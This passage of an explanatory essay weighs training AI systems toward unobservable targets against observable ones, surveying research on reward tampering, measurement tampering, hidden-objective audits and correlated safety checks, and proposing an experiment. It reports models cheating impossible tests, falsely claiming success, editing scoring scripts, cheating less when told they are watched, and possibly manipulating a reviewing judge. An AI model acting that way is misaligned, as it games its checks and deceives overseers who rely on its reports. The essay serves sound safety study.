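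In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) found different errors with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 American voters deliberated about national policy. Participants' hostility toward the opposing party, measured by five questions, fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants simulated by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile after reading the briefing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, hostility fell, but the changes were five to seven times too large. DeepSeek V3 produced almost no change.

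In one control, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with encyclopaedia articles on topics like pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among real people who had deliberated. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. The result also suggests that some of the measured change was a reaction to long text in the prompt, whatever its subject.

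Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the models. The Korean session lasted three days and included expert presentations and moderators. The American participants also had moderated discussions, while in the main test the models only read a briefing. When Wali and Tayyab added a discussion between several models, GPT-5.1's error shrank but Gemini's became much larger.

Neither study trained a model on the results of earlier deliberations, which might work better. There would be data to try this for public deliberation. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models influence their users' views, uses four large American polls that recorded opinions before and after deliberation, and reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run over 150 polls. Researchers could train a predictor on a hundred of these polls and test it on the rest. If it did well, that would support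 using it to predict what a group of citizens would conclude after a similar event, but it wouldn't show whether it could predict what twelve experts would decide about one application after a month.

A predictor should at least indicate when it lacks the information to make a prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked language models to judge whether an assistant had leaked one user's data to another. This required them to imagine what the assistant would have answered in a second run. On average across seven models, the imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible values. Xu also gave the models cases that nobody could have decided from the information available, along with an option to say so. The models chose this option only 12.6% of the time on average, and the most cautious model did so 24% of the time.

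Imagining one missing value is very different from predicting a deliberation, so the 1.2% is not an estimate of how often the foundation's predictor would be right. The low rate of abstention is more relevant. If the predictor behaves the same way, it will return a confident verdict on an ambitious proposal even when its training data contain nothing relevant to the answer.

### Tasks with a hidden answer

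Researchers can also study the problem on tasks where they know the answer but withhold it from training. They can then measure directly whether a model learns the right thing from imperfect signals.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. They measured how far this training closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right, a strong model trained on its labels gets 81%, and one trained on correct labels gets 90%, the training has closed 21 points of the 30-point gap, or 70%.

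On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, provided that training included an extra term encouraging it to be confident in its own answers. Results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which is the tested task closest to predicting a panel's judgment. On that task, ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

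The foundation could copy the experiment by training its system on hour-long ratings and testing it against day-long ones. Recovering 70% of the difference between an hour and a day would be good evidence that the system had learned more than the officers' hasty mistakes, but it still might recover none of the difference between a day and a month. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate their supervisors' errors more easily than the tested models did.

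A benchmark of this kind also becomes a target for optimisation. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Wen and others in which AI agents tried to optimise the share of the gap recovered, a measure designed by human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if AI agents later design their own measures, any flaw in a measure will pass into all the research that optimises it.

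Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets for a closely related problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In one, a short computer program puts a diamond in a vault, then runs code meant to steal or protect it. Three measurements check the vault's contents by shine, hardness and a printed description. A thief can get past the hardness test by leaving an equally hard rock, and other code can make the printed description mention a diamond that isn't there.

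The measurements are always right in the easy examples but sometimes wrong in the hard ones, and the training data don't show which measurements are wrong. The task is to separate real successes from fakes among the cases where every measurement indicates a diamond. Roger and colleagues score a method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so guessing would score 50%.

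Several of their methods start with a model trained to predict the measurements and then examine its internal activations. One trains a simple classifier to recognise cases where the measurements contradict each other, since a contradiction suggests that something has interfered with them. It then applies the classifier to cases where all the measurements agree.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper contradicts itself about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. In the second dataset, an AI in a story has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors instead. The methods that examined activations helped there too, but remained far behind the trained detector, which was almost perfect. The third dataset contained programs that might pass their tests but still be wrong, and there no method came much closer than the baselines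 to the trained detector.

The stories also showed a danger in training on easy cases. Some methods did worse than guessing because a feature that went with good outcomes in the easy examples went with bad ones in the hard examples. The same could happen to the foundation if it trained a detector on applications where an hour of deliberation would obviously lead to the same verdict as a month. The detector might learn that preliminary results are a good sign, and then reject ambitious proposals that lack them but that the panel would have approved for their methods.

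The published results are probably a little optimistic for anyone in the foundation's position. Roger and colleagues used the true answers on hard examples to decide which methods to present in the main text. The foundation couldn't pick the best method this way without month-long verdicts.

In these benchmarks, the model probably represents whether the diamond is in the vault, because the code determines that fact and it helps the model predict the measurements. A model that predicts officers' ratings, however, might represent what officers like without representing what a panel would conclude. The benchmarks can therefore show whether a method finds a hidden fact in a model, but not whether the foundation's model represents what the panel would conclude.

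### Looking for a hidden objective

The formal results leave open whether the network has learned an objective that gives it a reason to tamper. Inspecting the trained system could help answer this. Researchers test their ability to find such objectives in auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a hidden objective and other groups investigate the model without knowing what that objective is.

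Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models used to train chatbots. Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found this objective, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 20% chance that its system has a hidden objective, and asks a team to look for it. If such teams find hidden objectives 75% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean report reduces that chance to about 6%. But the 75% rate comes from only four teams, three of which succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%, even if the teams were a random sample. At 19%, a clean report would reduce the chance only to 17%. All four teams also studied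 the same model, so their results don't show how well teams would find a different objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and used an AI agent as the investigator. Some tools that worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. This is a reason for caution about objectives that nobody planted, because ordinary training might produce something harder to find or too vague to count as an objective.

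If investigators discovered that the foundation's system was trying to control its ratings, that would be a problem whatever the panel would have decided about any application. Auditing games can therefore support the claim that a system won't tamper, even if the panel never gives a verdict. They are much less useful for checking whether the system's judgments match what the panel would decide, because finding out how much weight the system gives to preliminary results doesn't show how much weight is right.

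### A veto before launch

Eliezer Yudkowsky described an unobservable target for the whole of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agree. As a safeguard, he considered a "last judge", a person who could review the predicted result and veto it before it took effect.

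A veto takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know V(x). It could prevent results that any reasonable person would reject, such as a plan to give the whole budget to applicants with fabricated data, and those may well be the failures that matter most.

Smaller errors are harder to judge this way, because people choose an idealised target when they don't fully trust their present judgement. Suppose the panel would have approved the 800 ambitious proposals that the officers rated low. One system follows the panel and funds them, and another follows the officers and rejects them. A last judge who thinks like the officers would find the first system's list alarming and the second's sensible, and so would veto the system that tracks the target and let the other one through.

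The foundation could give the last judge more time and advice, but the judge would then start to resemble the panel that the foundation cannot convene. The system could also manipulate the judge. Even if the verdict were not used in training, a system whose goal was to have its plan carried out would have a reason to present the plan attractively. Showing the judge the original applications and the bare list of decisions would reduce this risk, but a long list is hard to assess without a summary.

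### Errors that the checks share

The foundation could combine all these methods. Its system might agree with week-long panels, do well on tasks with hidden answers, show no sign of a hidden objective and propose nothing that a last judge would veto. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such evidence can look compelling and still be badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues write about plans to have AI agents do the research that determines whether the next generation of AI is safe. Researchers can't safely test whether a very capable system is aligned by deploying it and waiting for a disaster, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how relevant the results are. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic mistakes in these judgements, and AI agents trained on human approval to learn the same mistakes.

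Combining the results is another source of error. In one of their examples, ten papers each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming against its developers, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident that the model isn't scheming.

The effect can be large. Suppose the foundation considers its system equally likely to be good or bad and runs five checks. A good system passes them all, and a bad one has a 20% chance of passing each. If the checks are independent, a system that passes all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being bad. But suppose all five checks rely on the assumption that a month's deliberation works like a week's, only longer. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance this assumption is false, in which case a bad system would pass every check. The chance that a system with five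 passes is bad then rises to about 1 in 11. A hundred more checks that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce that chance.

As with repeated audits, developers can make this worse by adjusting a system until it passes. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those human reviewers are used to, and may produce more research than people have time to check.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments can go wrong in this way, but they don't measure how often. Their evidence about existing models is mixed. The models' developers report that when a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

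The foundation could reduce the danger by choosing checks that would fail for different reasons. For instance, week-long panels depend on an assumption about time, while an auditing game depends on how well investigators can find objectives. But only some of the checks provide evidence about the panel's verdict, and those all rely on some assumption about how the panel would differ from what the foundation can observe. The auditing game doesn't test that assumption, so it can't make up for an error in it.

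In most sciences, later experiments expose errors of this kind. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anybody discovers the mistake. When the target is never realised, no later experiment can compare the assessment with it, even if the stakes are low. The foundation could fund the wrong proposals for decades without finding out that the panel would have disagreed.

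They see two ways to justify relying on a substitute task. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict performance on the real task, or they could get better at evaluating the real task directly. For the foundation, the second would mean holding at least some of the month-long meetings. Evaluating directly is impossible for a target such as centuries of reflection, so developers would depend on a theory of generalisation that nobody yet has.

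## Which experiment could weigh the two risks against each other?

Supporters and critics of unobservable targets worry about different failures. To choose between them, the foundation would need to know how often each failure happens under the same conditions. The main studies described so far measured the following:

| Study | Tampering | Agreement with the target | Target on record |
|---|---|---|---|
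| Gabor and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with hidden tests | Correct programs |
| Gui | Only searches for the answer | No | The developers' own fixes |
| Wu and Tang | Yes | Yes | Programs that pass the original tests |
| Uesato and colleagues | Yes | Yes | True points in a simulated world |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Independent tests and known correct decisions |
| Heath | Yes | Yes | One box in the hole |
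| Wang and colleagues | No, only gaming | Yes | Scores from two larger reward models |
| Burns and colleagues | No | Yes | Correct labels |
| Evans and colleagues | No | Yes | People's judgements after a few minutes |
| Jang and colleagues | No | Yes | The result of a three-day public deliberation |

The studies that measured both failures used targets that a program can check. The studies that used human deliberation gave the models nothing to tamper with. Every study also had a recorded target, so none measured both failures in a system trained towards a judgement that nobody had made.

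### An illustration with losses

Let e be the share of decisions in which a system trained towards an unobservable target departs from it without anyone noticing, and let L_e be the average loss from such an error. Let t be the share of decisions in which a system trained towards an observable target tampers, and L_t the average loss from that. As a simple illustration, the unobservable target is the better choice if

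e × L_e < t × L_t.

Suppose experimenters watch the foundation's system make 1,000 decisions with access to its own evaluation and catch it tampering in 20. The tampering rate t is then about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. If one case of tampering does as much harm as ten ordinary errors, the unobservable target is better as long as e is below 20%. Given the uncertainty in t, that threshold could be between 13% and 31%.

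But the foundation can't tell which side of the threshold it is on, because without any panel verdicts, e could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the panel checked 300 random cases and agreed with the system every time, the foundation could be 95% confident that e is below about 1%, and the unobservable target would clearly be the better choice. But that check would take 300 person-years of work and put the panel's verdicts on record.

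The inequality also leaves out tampering with the predictor that stands in for the panel, and undetected errors by a system with an observable target. If the first happens in 1% of decisions and the second in 5%, with the same losses as before, the threshold for e falls from 20% to 15%.

Supporters may reply that tampering could be far worse than ten ordinary errors. If it does as much harm as 100, then t × L_t is 2, and the inequality holds even if the system gets every decision wrong. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the unobservable target prevents the tampering. If the system tampered with its predictor just as often and as harmfully, the two losses would cancel and only the ordinary errors would remain to compare.

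If experimenters saw no tampering in 1,000 decisions, they could conclude only that the tampering rate t is probably below 0.3%. If each case of tampering caused a disaster as bad as a million ordinary errors, the expected loss could still be up to 3,000 ordinary errors per decision.

### A direct test

Everitt and colleagues call for researchers to turn their design principles into practical algorithms and check that these work where reward tampering is possible. They refer to the platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) proposed in *REALab* as a possible "unit test" for tampering incentives. A test for the foundation would also have to check whether the system agrees with a deliberation it has never seen.

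That deliberation has to be short enough to carry out in practice. Suppose a panel of three reviewers spends a day on each of 300 applications and reaches a verdict. This takes 900 person-days, or about four person-years. The panels meet only after all training has ended, so there are no verdicts on these applications for a system to find during training. The experimenters then compare every system with the same 300 verdicts.

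They train four groups of systems on other applications:

- **Influenceable evaluator.** Officers rate each decision after reading the system's summary and reasons, and the system can write to the folder that contains the ratings.
- **Randomly audited evaluator.** The set-up is the same, but after each decision a random draw sends 5% of cases to a day-long panel, whose verdict replaces the officers' rating.
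- **Independent evaluation.** Officers judge the original documents without seeing anything the system wrote, and a program that the system can't reach scores its decisions against theirs.
- **Predictor.** A model uses the officers' independent judgements to estimate what a day-long panel would conclude, and the system earns reward for matching the estimate. No day-long verdict enters the training.

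The experimenters should run the predictor group twice. In the first run, the predictor is as isolated as the scoring program under independent evaluation. Both groups then depend on the same officers' judgements, so a difference in tracking would come from the attempt to predict the longer deliberation. In the second, the system writes the summaries that the predictor reads, which would show whether the system learns to manipulate a predictor that stands in for a panel.

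All the systems also need the same information about who is watching. If only the audited systems knew about audits, the experimenters could mistake the effect of a warning for the effect of the training. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. It cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. When told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, it cheated on 8. With the sentence "This session is recorded." it cheated on 6.

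The choice of tasks also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model does when no honest solution exists from tests of whether it takes a shortcut when an honest solution is available. The foundation needs the second kind because most of its applications can be assessed honestly.

### Counting tampering correctly

To measure tampering, experimenters need to know how much of it they miss. Ghosh's tasks made this possible for cheating, since any program that passed had to be a cheat. Fixed rules applied to a record of the agents' actions caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a language model acting as judge caught all 55. These agents gamed the tests by writing special cases into their programs and left the tests themselves alone, but a detector can miss tampering too. If it finds tampering in 2% of decisions but catches only half of the cases, the true rate is 4%,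 which would raise the threshold for e in the earlier illustration from 20% to 40%. Experimenters can estimate the share they miss by planting their own tampering and checking how much the detector finds.

A detector can also produce false positives. In Ghosh's pilot with a small model, a label based only on actions marked nine runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent had edited a contradictory test and disclosed the edit.

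Even an accurate count of tampering doesn't show how much damage it does. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with and without an extra "reset" action that let them tamper. By the end of training, the agents that had this action used it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. Yet their learning collapsed, and they did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. The experimenters therefore have to measure tracking in the same runs where they count tampering.

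Researchers should repeat the whole test with at least three models of increasing capability. On Ghosh's impossible tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 cheated in 1.7% of runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 21.7% and Opus 5.5 in 2.8%, so a comparison of only two models could suggest that stronger models cheat far more or far less, depending on the pair.

### Which results would favour each side

Supporters would have a good case if tampering increased with capability wherever somebody records the target, even under independent evaluation, but stayed rare in the predictor group. That group would also have to match the day-long verdicts about as well as the others. These results would suggest that capable systems get past the isolation around real judgements, and that they tamper less when no such judgement exists.

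Critics would have a good case if independent evaluation kept tampering as low as the predictor did and matched the panels better. Leaving the target unrecorded would then reduce accuracy without adding protection. The critics' case would be even stronger if systems in the predictor group learned to write summaries that misled the predictor.

The result could easily be mixed. Here is what the losses might look like with invented numbers, if tampering again costs ten times as much as an ordinary error:

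| Training | Tampering | Disagreement with the day-long panel | Loss per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenceable evaluator | 6% | 20% | 80 |
| Randomly audited evaluator | 3% | 10% | 40 |
| Independent evaluation | 1% | 12% | 22 |
| Predictor | 0.5% | 18% | 23 |

Independent evaluation does slightly better than the predictor. The predictor would be better if tampering were more than 12 times as bad as an error. The experiment can measure the two rates, but the foundation has to decide how bad each failure is.

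The tampering rate is also easier to measure precisely than the disagreement rate. A system can make thousands of decisions overnight, enough to distinguish 0.5% tampering from 1%. Each verdict takes a day, and there are only 300 of them, which would barely be enough to distinguish 12% disagreement from 18%.

According to a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every sufficiently capable and robust agent will reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the mistakes. So if the officers reliably undervalue ambitious proposals, a more capable system in the predictor group would copy this error more faithfully. But Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels often did better than those labels. The direct test would show which effect is larger for judgements about grants.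 If disagreement with the day-long panels grew with capability, a good result from today's models would not reassure us about later ones.

### Experiments that come close

Several studies already contain parts of this design. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), two small language models worked on machine learning tasks, sometimes with write access to the script that scored them. When they had access, the agents changed the scoring in half of the runs. They never succeeded in compromising the score when the script was locked, though those runs took about 25% to 31% longer. A trusted copy of the script supplied the true score. But Atinafu and Cohen didn't train the models, so the experiment can't show what the models would learn under either arrangement.

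*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using an evaluator with known loopholes, and used a strict evaluator only to audit the results. The strict evaluator corresponds to the day-long panel, since no model received its scores as a reward.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports both the reward an agent observed and its performance on the intended task. In one environment, a simulated robot arm could find a hidden button worth 50 points that didn't count towards its true performance. The researchers also trained an agent directly on the true reward. The foundation could similarly train one more system on day-long verdicts for other applications, to show how well any system can match the panel.

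The closest match is the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which compared training on a proxy alone, training with random audits and training on the gold reward for every answer. But their proxies were trained on pairs of answers ranked by the gold reward. When they used a proxy to pick the best of 64 answers, the share of the gain in proxy reward that didn't reflect better answers was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. The foundation's predictor would have no pairs ranked by the panel, a condition that none of these experiments included.

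### Can a system predict the panel better than people can?

Christiano's test, in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, is simpler because it only compares how well an AI system and a human predict the result of an extended deliberation. The foundation could run it on the same 300 applications. Before each panel met, the system and an officer would read the same documents and each give a probability that the panel would approve. The panel would see neither forecast. If the system gave 80%, the officer gave 60% and the panel approved, their squared errors would be 0.04 and 0.16.

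The test needs a third forecaster that just repeats the officer's first impression. If most panels end up where an officer started, this forecaster will do well without modeling deliberation. In the study by Jang and colleagues, a forecast that discussion would change nothing outperformed all six language models. The test is more informative when deliberation changes people's minds, and according to *DeliberationBench*, substantial net changes of opinion are not uncommon in deliberative polls.

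The system also must not already know the results, as all six models in the Korean study did. The foundation can avoid this problem by holding new panels after the system is trained, but researchers who use old polls have to worry about it. The Korean study didn't compare the models with human forecasters, so it isn't a full version of Christiano's test.

Christiano argues that, with a strong predictor, any failure of the system comes either from a wrong prediction or from something that would also have gone wrong under human oversight. This assumes the system acts on its predictions, but a network could predict the panel's verdicts very well and still decide applications by some other rule. Christiano also points out that every approach to oversight needs the system to "go along with it", because a capable system would have many chances to cut people out. Unlike the prediction test, the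 direct test measures both problems, because it compares the system's decisions with the verdicts and gives the system something to tamper with.

### From a day to a month, or to centuries

Even a clear result would apply only to panels that meet for a day. According to Bowkis and colleagues, success on a substitute task supports a conclusion about the real one only if performance on the two tasks is closely linked, and if both the link and the performance itself survive the move from training to deployment. The direct test could provide evidence about the move to deployment, for instance by using applications from new fields of research. But it couldn't show how closely success with a day-long panel is linked to success with a month-long one, and nobody could ever check the link to a deliberation that lasts centuries.

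The tampering results would probably carry over more easily, because whether a system can gain by editing a folder of ratings doesn't depend on how long an imaginary panel deliberates. But the results might not hold for a much more capable system.

The test's verdicts would also be more definite than the foundation's real target, because the experimenters have to choose the reviewers, the documents, the order of discussion and the options on the ballot. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes a related point about deliberative polls, where participants choose from options somebody else wrote. Some sociologists regard public opinion as an artefact of how people frame the questions.

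Having a second panel judge some of the applications would show roughly how often a verdict reached in a day depends on who is on the panel. But a month of argument might bring two such panels closer to agreement or drive them further apart, and their disagreement after a day doesn't show which.
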